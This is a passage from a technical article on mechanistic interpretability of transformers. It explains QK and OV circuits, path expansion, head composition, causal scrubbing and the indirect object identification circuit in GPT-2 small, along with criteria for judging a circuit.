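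That evidence concerns features. For circuits, Rai and colleagues list three criteria: faithfulness, minimality (every component is necessary) and completeness (no component is missing). None of these measures whether a person can understand the circuit, so a circuit could score well on all three and still be unintelligible.

The condition that a circuit be understandable is hard to fix by making it more precise. If "understandable" means understandable in principle, every part of a network would qualify, because a person with unlimited time could follow any sequence of multiplications. If it means understandable in practice, a part of a model could become a circuit just because someone wrote better visualisation software.

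The condition may also become less suitable as models grow more capable. Bereska and Gavves expect that, as models surpass human abilities, their features may become more abstract and less like human ideas, so they define features without reference to people. Barez and colleagues similarly allow for concepts with no natural human description, although they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable ones. If circuits had to be understandable, the most important machinery in a very capable model might contain no circuits. The claim that networks consist of understandable circuits would also become empty, because any part that people couldn't understand would not count as a circuit.

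I would not require a circuit to be understood. Neuroscientists use "neural circuit" for a population of connected neurons that carries out some function, whether or not anyone has studied it. The best argument for the requirement is that the field exists to find algorithms people can follow, and a word that covers any tangle of components would be of little use to it. But requiring a circuit to be sparse, or to be responsible for some behaviour, already excludes most tangles. Researchers can then report separately how well they understand the circuit and what their evidence is.

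### The case for a loose term

A young field can reasonably leave some of its terms loosely defined. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda called even the question of what mechanistic interpretability is "annoyingly fuzzy". Bereska and Gavves describe the field as pre-paradigmatic and cite the elusive notion of a feature as a sign of this.

The circuits researchers find may not have clear boundaries either. Nanda observes that almost every part of a model usually contributes a little to a behaviour, while some parts contribute far more, so any cutoff for what to include in a circuit is partly a choice. One answer to a forum question, *What is a circuit?*, describes the circuits found in practice as "Generally, not crisp". A forum answer is weak evidence, but it agrees with Nanda's observation.

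Keeping strictly to the 2020 definition could also have been limiting, because attention heads could not have been nodes. Rai and colleagues recount that researchers instead extended the word "circuit" to connections between the outputs of transformer components, and that some used it for general flows of information. Their review includes any of this work whose goal is to find computational pathways that connect components or features.

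That policy is sensible for deciding what to put in a survey but bad for deciding whether two models share a circuit, since the answer depends on what counts as a circuit. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery* uses both a loose sense and a strict one. It quotes Nanda for the general idea and acknowledges that precise definitions vary. For its own experiments on speech models, it distinguishes weight circuits from edge circuits, which are subgraphs of the model's computational graph.

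## QK and OV circuits: the two matrices of an attention head

Attention has no fixed weights between features, but Elhage and colleagues showed how to separate the part of a head that changes with the prompt from the parts that stay fixed. The fixed parts are two matrices: the QK circuit, which the head uses to compute where to attend, and the OV circuit, which it uses to compute what to write.

### From four weight matrices to two

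Call the position that a head reads from the source, and the position where it adds its output the destination. (A position can also be its own source.) Let $x_j$ be the vector in the residual stream at position $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the proportion in which destination $i$ draws on source $j$. Given these proportions, the usual description of a head has three steps:

1. At each source, the head computes a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
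2. At each destination, it averages the value vectors in the given proportions: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds the result, $h(x)_i = W_O r_i$, to the stream.

No non-linear function comes between these steps, so one can substitute each into the next:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write this as

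$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

The two factors in the tensor product $\otimes$ act on different things. $A$ only mixes vectors across positions, and $W_O W_V$ only transforms the vector at each position separately, so the two operations can be applied in either order.

The proportions come from the other two matrices. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the destination and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at the source, and the attention score for the pair is their dot product:

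$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

Softmax then turns the scores at each destination into positive weights that add up to 1, with later positions masked out. If $x$ is a matrix with one column per position, the whole attention pattern is

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

(Implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which this formula leaves out.) The four matrices therefore affect the model only through two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.

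In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers often study, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works internally with 64. A head's QK and OV matrices are each 768 × 768, with 589,824 entries, but their rank is at most 64, so the head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream. In practice, models run with the smaller factor matrices because using the multiplied-out ones would be far slower.

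The products are still better to study than the four original matrices. Nanda explains that a product stays the same if you double every entry of one factor and halve every entry of the other, or put any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. The individual numbers in a query, key or value vector are therefore largely arbitrary, and there is little reason to expect them to mean anything.

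The two products have the same shape, but $W_{QK}$ takes two vectors, one from the destination and one from the source, and returns a number, while $W_{OV}$ takes one vector and returns another.

### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the two matrices can be studied separately, even though both read from the same residual stream. They imagine running an attention-only model (one without MLP layers) on a prompt, saving every head's attention pattern, and then running the model again with the saved patterns instead of computing new ones. Apart from normalisation, softmax is the model's only non-linear step, and the second run skips it, so the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

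For a given source token, the destination affects only the scale of the vector it receives from a head. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", suppose a head attends to "Colosseum" from both "in" and "of". Both positions receive the same vector, $W_{OV}\, x_j$, scaled by their attention weights.

The argument separates the two jobs of one head, but heads in a deep model can still depend on one another. What an early head writes can change where a later head attends, and freezing the attention patterns blocks that influence. In a model with MLP layers, the logits remain non-linear even when the patterns are frozen.

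### From tokens to tokens

The entries of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ refer to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning of their own. To interpret the matrices, Elhage and colleagues use matrix multiplication to express them in terms of the vocabulary, so that each entry refers to a pair of tokens.

They start with a one-layer, attention-only model. Its computation is a product with one factor for each stage: embed the tokens, apply the attention layer, and unembed. The attention layer adds its heads' outputs to what was already in the stream, so its factor is a sum:

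$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and Id leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

This step is called path expansion. Each term now describes one route from an input token to the logits. The first is the direct path, which involves no head, and each of the others passes through a single head.

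A head's term in the logits contains the full OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. For each source token, this matrix gives how much each possible next token's logit would rise or fall if the head attended only to that source. Substituting embeddings into the formula for the attention pattern gives the full QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$. For each pair of tokens, this matrix gives the attention score when one attends to the other, ignoring position.

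Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives each matrix around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model in this way to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but it is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

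In a one-layer model, each head's effect involves three tokens: a source, a destination, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the source from the destination. In one of their examples, "Israel" followed later by "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Many other skip-trigrams copy earlier text. For example, a tokenizer may treat " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split the name without the space into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can then attend back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

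A single head cannot learn any set of skip-trigrams it likes. Take a head that helps to complete two phrases, "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The numbers here are invented:

- At "in", the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.8. At "at", it attends to "keep" with weight 0.6.
- With full attention on "keep", the head would raise the logit of "mind" by 3 and that of "bay" by 2.

Multiplying the attention weight by the OV effect gives the change in each logit:

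| Text so far | Attention to "keep" | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| keep … at | 0.6 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

The head raises the two correct phrases, but it also raises the incorrect "keep in bay" by 1.6 and "keep at mind" by 1.8. It raises "keep at mind" more than the correct "keep at bay".

Different numbers would not solve the problem. The effect of the head has the form

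$$f(\text{source}, \text{destination}, \text{next}) = f_1(\text{source}, \text{destination}) \times f_2(\text{source}, \text{next})$$

The current token appears only in the first factor and the next token only in the second, so when the source is "keep", the effects on "mind" and "bay" stay in the ratio 3 to 2 whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues call the unwanted combinations skip-trigram bugs and report finding them frequently, though they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting.

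The model as a whole can get round this, for example by using a second head with a different OV circuit, as Nanda notes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another head attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 from "at" and hardly at all from "in", and that its OV circuit lowers "mind" by 3 and raises "bay" by 1. After "keep … at", the two heads together leave "mind" unchanged and raise "bay" by 1.8. The direct path could also favour "bay" after "at", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. A bug in one head's matrices therefore lets us predict that head's contribution, but the bug may not show up in the model's final output.

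Single entries need the same caution. A head may have no weight for a useful skip-trigram because another head already handles it. QK entries for different destination tokens are not directly comparable, because softmax is applied separately to each destination's scores. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly correct way to normalise these entries.

### Testing whether a head copies

Billions of entries call for a summary. The behaviour that Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect was copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. They used eigenvalues for this. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales:

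$$M v = \lambda v$$

If $M$ is the full OV circuit, the eigenvector $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ means attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. The tokens might be plural words or different capitalisations of one word.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model as significantly copying because their eigenvalues were positive enough, which agreed with an inspection of the matrices by eye. The calculation takes little compute because the nonzero eigenvalues can be found from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows.

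Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token, however. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV circuit, in which each column shows the effect of attending to one of them:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it passes the test perfectly. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here $-1 + 4 = 3$, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that attending to a token raises its own logit on average across tokens.

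The definition of copying is also unclear. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. They kept the eigenvalue test as a working measure and treated a positive result as strong but not conclusive evidence of copying.

### How heads compose

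A model with two attention layers can do more than apply a longer list of skip-trigrams, because heads in the second layer read what heads in the first have written. A head reads the stream in three ways, through its queries, keys and values, so there are three kinds of composition:

- In Q-composition, an earlier head's output at the destination changes the query, and so changes what the later head looks for.
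- In K-composition, an earlier head's output at the source changes the key, and so changes which positions match.
- In V-composition, an earlier head's output at the source becomes part of what the later head moves.

Nanda illustrates Q-, K- and V-composition with "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and extends the idea to other components, such as MLP layers. In Q-composition, an earlier component may add information at "in" that a location should come next. In K-composition, an earlier component may mark "Tower" as the end of a proper noun, which helps later heads attend to it. In V-composition, if the stream at "Tower" already contains the information that the tower is in Paris, a later head can move that information to "in".

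The first two kinds explain why the full QK circuit of a second-layer head contains earlier heads. Suppose the first layer has only one head, $g$, which adds $g_i$ to the stream at position $i$. The second-layer head then reads $x_i + g_i$ at the destination and $x_j + g_j$ at the source, where $x$ is now the embedding. Its score for the pair is

$$(x_i + g_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + g_j)$$

which expands into four terms:

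$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; g_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^T W_{QK}\, g_j \;+\; g_i^T W_{QK}\, g_j$$

The first term compares the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model. The second comes from Q-composition, the third from K-composition, and the last from both together. Because $g_j$ is itself a sum over the positions that $g$ attended to, the third term equals

$$\sum_k A^g_{jk}\; x_i^T\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^g\, x_k$$

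When a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output, the later head's QK circuit includes the earlier head's OV matrix and attention pattern. The later head can then give position $j$ a high score because of a token at another position $k$. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on this because they use information about each token that an earlier head has copied to the position after it.

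*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies the same expansion to the scores of selected heads in six trained diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. The term in which the relevant first-layer heads supply both the query and the key contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4. This makes sense because a masked position has no token of its own to match, so the head has to match on information about its neighbours.

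V-composition is different because two heads that move information in sequence act like a single head. If head $h$ moves what head $g$ has already moved, the pair has the attention pattern $A^h A^g$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$. Elhage and colleagues call this pair a virtual attention head. If a two-layer model has 12 heads in each layer, the path expansion of its logits has one direct path, 24 terms for single heads and 144 for virtual heads. GPT-2 small, with 12 such layers, has 9,504 possible pairs of an earlier and a later head, not counting longer chains.

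Most of these pairs may do very little. To check this, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with the same saved attention patterns. In the first run, the heads added nothing to the stream, which left only the direct path. In the second, each head added the output it had computed during the first, when it could read only the embeddings, so the logits also included the effects of single heads. A third run added the effects of the virtual heads, and the prediction error hardly changed. The experiment did not test Q- and K-composition, because their effects were already present in the saved patterns.

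Measuring composition directly from weights has proved harder. For K-composition between an earlier head $g$ and a later head $h$, Elhage and colleagues used

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{g} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{g} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is high if the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. Their original diagram for the two-layer model showed significant composition with only one first-layer head. They later found a bug: to save time, their software had reordered the matrices in the product, which is safe for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The corrected diagram showed more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens. A LessWrong post, *formalizing composition*, also tried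 to define a measure and concluded that its first attempt was not fine-grained enough for real systems.

### A circuit that every head has

Circuits in this sense don't have to be discovered, because every attention head has exactly one QK circuit and one OV circuit. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 144 of each. These circuits exist before training begins, and Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of randomly initialised OV circuits to see what chance would produce. They exist even if no one understands what the head does, or if ablating the head changes nothing.

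Parts of a QK or OV circuit may have no effect on the output. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a theoretical study of small attention models, identifies whole blocks of entries in both matrices that play no role in computing the prediction. These blocks are still part of what the study calls the "KQ and OV circuits". A definition that requires a circuit to be responsible for some behaviour would exclude them.

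This sense is closest to the feature-and-weight circuit. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are feature directions in the residual stream, written as column vectors, then $n_1^T W_{QK}\, n_2$ has the same form as the edge weight in *Zoom In*. It measures how much having $n_1$ at the destination and $n_2$ at the source adds to the attention score. $W_{OV}$ similarly gives a fixed weight from a feature at the source to a feature at the destination, but the attention pattern multiplies that weight by an amount that depends on the prompt. The two matrices can therefore supply the connections for a circuit in the 2020 sense, but they don't determine which features to connect.

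Some newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ because it has its own query and output weights, but heads in the same group share the key weights in $W_{QK}$ and the value weights in $W_{OV}$. According to *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026), Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads and uses grouped-query attention.

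### Which matrix, and how many heads

People use "the QK circuit" for two different matrices. Nanda uses it for the bare matrix $W_{QK}$ and calls the token-to-token version the "full QK-circuit". Elhage and colleagues, including Nanda, use "QK circuit" for the token-to-token version and have no separate name for the bare matrix. Nanda notes the conflict in his glossary and warns that it "could easily get confusing".

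In the bare sense, every QK circuit in a model is fixed after training, but in the full sense, this is true only for heads in the first layer. The full QK circuit of a later head includes the attention patterns of earlier heads, which change with the prompt. The full matrix is also larger, with about 50,000 rows in GPT-2 small compared with 768 for the bare matrix.

Later papers mostly use "circuit" to mean the matrices alone. *RoVE* (2026), which proposes a new way to encode position in attention, defines the two circuits as $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls the same matrices the "QK Unit" and the "OV Unit", which avoids the overused word "circuit".

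*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) moves further away by equating the QK circuit with the attention map $A$ itself. It therefore calls the QK circuit already legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV circuit the opaque half of the head. But an attention pattern is a set of activations for one prompt. A plot shows where the head attended but not which properties of the two positions produced the score, which is what someone studying $W_{QK}$ wants to know.

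The other ambiguity is in the original paper, where Elhage and colleagues use "circuit" both for each of the two matrices inside a head and for mechanisms that span several heads. They write that ordinary transformers contain some circuits that are "primarily attentional", and that induction heads in other models often use more complex circuits than the minimal pair of heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses only the second sense in its summary of the paper, which it credits with identifying a circuit of previous-token heads and induction heads. That circuit has at least two heads, so it contains at least two QK circuits and two OV circuits.

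### Rotary embeddings and layer normalisation

The derivation above leaves out position and normalisation, and real models have both.

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position information to the input of the queries and keys. Many current language models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) by default, according to *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026). RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate more per token than others. In the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between their rotations matters, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

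In a simple invented example, a head has a single pair of coordinates that turns 60 degrees per token, and a query and a key both equal $(1, 0)$ before rotation. Their score is 1 if the tokens are at the same position, 0.5 if they are one token apart, −0.5 at two tokens and −1 at three, although the content of the tokens stays the same.

In general, the score becomes

$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T R(\Delta)\, W_K\, x_j$$

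where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for the distance $\Delta = i - j$. The head no longer has one QK matrix but a family of them, one for each distance. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits each member of the family into a static term and a positional one:

$$W_Q^T R(\Delta) W_K = W_Q^T W_K + W_Q^T [R(\Delta) - I]\, W_K$$

The static term is $W_{QK}$. Under RoPE it gives the exact score only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself, so a researcher who analyses it alone assumes that the positional term is small or unimportant for the head being studied. In some models this assumption partly holds by design. Nanda notes that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX rotate only a quarter of the coordinates. The rest contribute what *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) calls position-independent semantic matching.

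RoPE does not touch the values, so the OV circuit remains a single fixed matrix, as *RoVE* also points out.

Layer normalisation affects both circuits. Before a layer reads the stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights and biases. The division multiplies each position's vector by a number $c$ that depends on the prompt. Ignoring biases, the attention score becomes

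$$c_i\, c_j\; x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$$

For a given destination $i$, the factor $c_i$ is the same for every source, so it sharpens or flattens the attention pattern without changing which source ranks first. The factor $c_j$ differs between sources and can change their ranking. In the OV circuit, $c_j$ scales each source's contribution. Elhage and colleagues treat these factors as a variable reweighting of the paths, and acknowledge that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* omits normalisation from its equations for simplicity. Under either choice, entries read from the weights give only relative sizes, though $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are still correct.

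### QK and OV matrices in large models

Researchers have applied the decomposition to models far bigger than the ones it came from, where the full circuits describe less of what a head does. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ covers only the direct path from a token's embedding, through the head, to the logits. A head in the middle of a large model also reads what many earlier layers have added to the residual stream, and later layers process what it writes.

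Even so, the matrix can suggest what a head is for. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) proposes looking at selected parts of the token-to-token OV matrix. For example, the rows for countries may show that a head maps countries to related facts, and a copying head should have large values along the diagonal. The researcher has to choose which rows to look at, because a vocabulary of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible subsets. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) instead uses singular value decomposition to split a head's OV matrix into its most important directions, then converts these into tokens. It does this for heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that earlier studies had linked to factual answers.

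Bento used only a model's weights to measure how much position can affect a head's QK circuit. The measure, $\rho$, divides the squared size of the positional term by that of the static term and averages the result over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the length of the context. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low $\rho$ tended to score higher on a test for induction, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$, and in TinyLlama-1.1B they were among the lowest 7%. Bento concludes that low $\rho$ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. The data fit this conclusion, but a correlation across four models cannot establish that a head with high $\rho$ could never perform induction.

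He notes that $\rho$ measures a head's capacity, since a head that could respond to position may ignore it on a given input. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* compared capacity with use in every head of five models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. In the three models whose heads have 128 dimensions, the typical QK matrix needed 66 to 75 components to account for most of its variance, while the corresponding scores on real texts needed only 10 or 11. If ordinary text uses so little of what the weights allow, a complete description of $W_{QK}$ would mostly describe behaviour that hardly ever occurs.

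Some recent research suggests that a single head may not be the right unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a small (67-million-parameter) language model into simpler pieces. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. One piece of the query weights responds to certain forms of verbs like "is", and combines with a piece of the key weights to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Studying the $W_{QK}$ of one head at a time would show only fragments of this interaction.

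*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reaches a similar conclusion by training transformers on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known. The task required several independent updates. Some heads specialised in one update each, which would have been the simplest arrangement overall, but others combined to carry out a single update or contributed to several. The task constrains only the sum of what the heads write, so training can divide the work among them in many ways. Each head still has its own QK and OV circuits, but explaining one update may require collecting parts from several heads.

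## Circuits as subgraphs that perform a task

A task subgraph collects parts from anywhere in a model, according to whether a chosen behaviour depends on them. Researchers who look for one first make five choices:

- a computational graph of the model
- a set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour
- a metric, such as how far the logit of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one
- an ablation, which determines what an edge carries after its removal
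- a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for how far the result may differ from the full model's

Let $G$ be the full graph and $C$ a subset of its edges. To run $C$ on a prompt, researchers leave the edges in $C$ alone and ablate all the others. If $F(C)$ is the average of the metric over the prompts, then $C$ is a circuit for the task if it has few edges and

$$|F(G) - F(C)| \le \varepsilon$$

A single edge can be ablated because each component's input is a sum. For the edge from component $i$ to component $j$, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) subtracts what $i$ contributed and adds what it would have contributed on a corrupted prompt:

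$$\text{input}_j^{\text{patched}} = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

All the other components still receive the original output of $i$.

Unlike the 2020 definition, this one depends on the choice of prompts, metric and tolerance, so the same set of edges can be a circuit for one set of prompts and not for another.

### Causal scrubbing

Nanda credits this view of circuits to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a single test for almost any interpretation of a network, to replace the ad hoc checks researchers had relied on.

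The test needs a precise hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves write as $(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{I}, c)$. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the model's computational graph, $\mathcal{I}$ is a graph of the algorithm the researcher thinks the model follows, and $c$ matches each node of $\mathcal{I}$ to a node of $\mathcal{G}$. The hypothesis implies that any node of $\mathcal{G}$ without a counterpart in $\mathcal{I}$ is unimportant.

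In Redwood's example, the model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further component, C, don't matter. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should leave the model's behaviour intact:

- When the input is (5, 6, 7), the researcher can give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
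- The second and third numbers that reach A can come from any input, and so can everything that C passes to D.

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random reference input.
2. For each important input to the current node, pick a random example on which the matching node of $\mathcal{I}$ has the same value as on the reference.
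3. For all the unimportant inputs to that node, pick one random example and use their activations on it.
4. Repeat from step 2 for each important input, with its new example as the reference, until the paths reach the model's input.

With (5, 6, 7) as the reference, D might receive A's activation from (8, 0, 4), B's from (1, 9, 2) and C's from (0, 0, 0). If the hypothesis is correct, D's activation should still indicate that at least one number is greater than 3. The researcher averages the behaviour over many such runs and compares the average with the original model's behaviour.

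Redwood Research acknowledges that this test checks less than the hypothesis claims. It checks which inputs a component treats alike, so a component that represented "the first number is *not* greater than 3" would also pass in A's place.

The replacements come from real inputs because the claim being tested is that an activation carries no task-relevant information. Zero and mean ablation instead test whether the model still works with a value it may never produce. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many real ones. Suppose an activation is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later layer uses only its size. Mean ablation inserts 0, which changes what the later layer computes, but any resampled value still has size 1.

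*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit. Most circuit research makes a weaker claim. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that later work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered only hypotheses about which paths matter. To test such a hypothesis, researchers ablate the paths outside the circuit and leave those inside it unchanged. A circuit can pass this test even if everything researchers say about its individual nodes is wrong.

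### Whether a feature can be a node

In a discussion of causal scrubbing, Nanda contrasted the subgraph framing with the earlier one based on features. Features can be arbitrary directions that don't line up with any component of the model. In the subgraph framing, researchers study the components without having to show that they correspond to features, which avoids the difficulty of treating an attention head as a single feature.

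Kshitij Sachan, replying from Redwood's side, called the contrast slightly misleading, because researchers can rewrite a model into any equivalent form. If one direction in the output of an MLP layer seems important, they can replace the layer's single node with two:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(x) + \big(\text{MLP}(x) - f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the part of the output along that direction, and the second is the rest. Their sum hasn't changed, so the new graph computes the same function as the old one. But the researcher can now claim that the first node matters and the second doesn't.

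Sachan's reply means that a feature can be a node in a task subgraph, but it also allows almost any choice of graph. The function $f$ can be anything, including something the layer never computes as a separate step, so the more freely researchers rewrite a model, the less they can learn from the circuit about how the original computation is organised. In practice, most researchers have used the architecture's own components.

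### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known task subgraph, which is in GPT-2 small. This subgraph completes the sentences about Mary and John described earlier. A typical prompt begins with the two of them going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

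The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The metric was the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject, which averaged 3.56. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and gave it an average probability of 49% over the full vocabulary.

A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To test whether the model does something similar, Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as a node. To ablate a node, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves where names occur in the sentence, but not which names they are or whether any is repeated.

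They also introduced path patching, which changes what a head sends along some routes but not others:

1. Run the model on a prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Along the direct paths from one head to a chosen set of receivers, substitute the head's output from the three-name version. Direct paths can pass through the residual stream and MLP layers but not through other heads.
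3. Recompute everything after the receivers as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The researchers began with the logits as the receiver. Patching three late heads caused a large drop. These heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and appeared to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

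Next they patched the paths into the name movers' queries to learn why these heads attended to "Mary" and not "John". They found four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject). When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred, and the position signal has the larger effect. They then traced the values of these heads back to other heads that detect the repetition.

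The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | records which token came before |
| Duplicate token | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | sends the same signal by another route |
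| S-inhibition | "to" | the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | varies | replaces the name movers if someone ablates them |

Ablating all the name movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. Wang and colleagues added the eight backup heads with the largest effect to the circuit. They suspect that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

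The 26 attention heads were tested with every MLP layer left running. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those layers together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The heads are therefore not sufficient by themselves, though they are nearly sufficient when every MLP layer is intact.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. In their notation, $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $M \setminus K$ is the model after ablating a set of nodes $K$.

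Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For the 26 heads, this difference was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's score.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of a mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is faithful, but neither describes everything the model uses. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same nodes are missing from both. For every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit,

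$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $C$ is only one of the two identical circuits and $K$ contains all of it, $C \setminus K$ cannot do the task, but $M \setminus K$ still can.

There are too many sets to check them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers built sets one node at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain why they mattered.

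Minimality requires every node to make a difference in at least some situation. For each node $v$, there should be a set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. This condition allows for redundancy: a backup head may do nothing until the name movers are missing. Every node passed, although for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

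Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which was better than the full circuit's. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the node-by-node search found equally large differences in both circuits. The larger circuit therefore accounts better for the redundancy, but it doesn't include everything the model uses.

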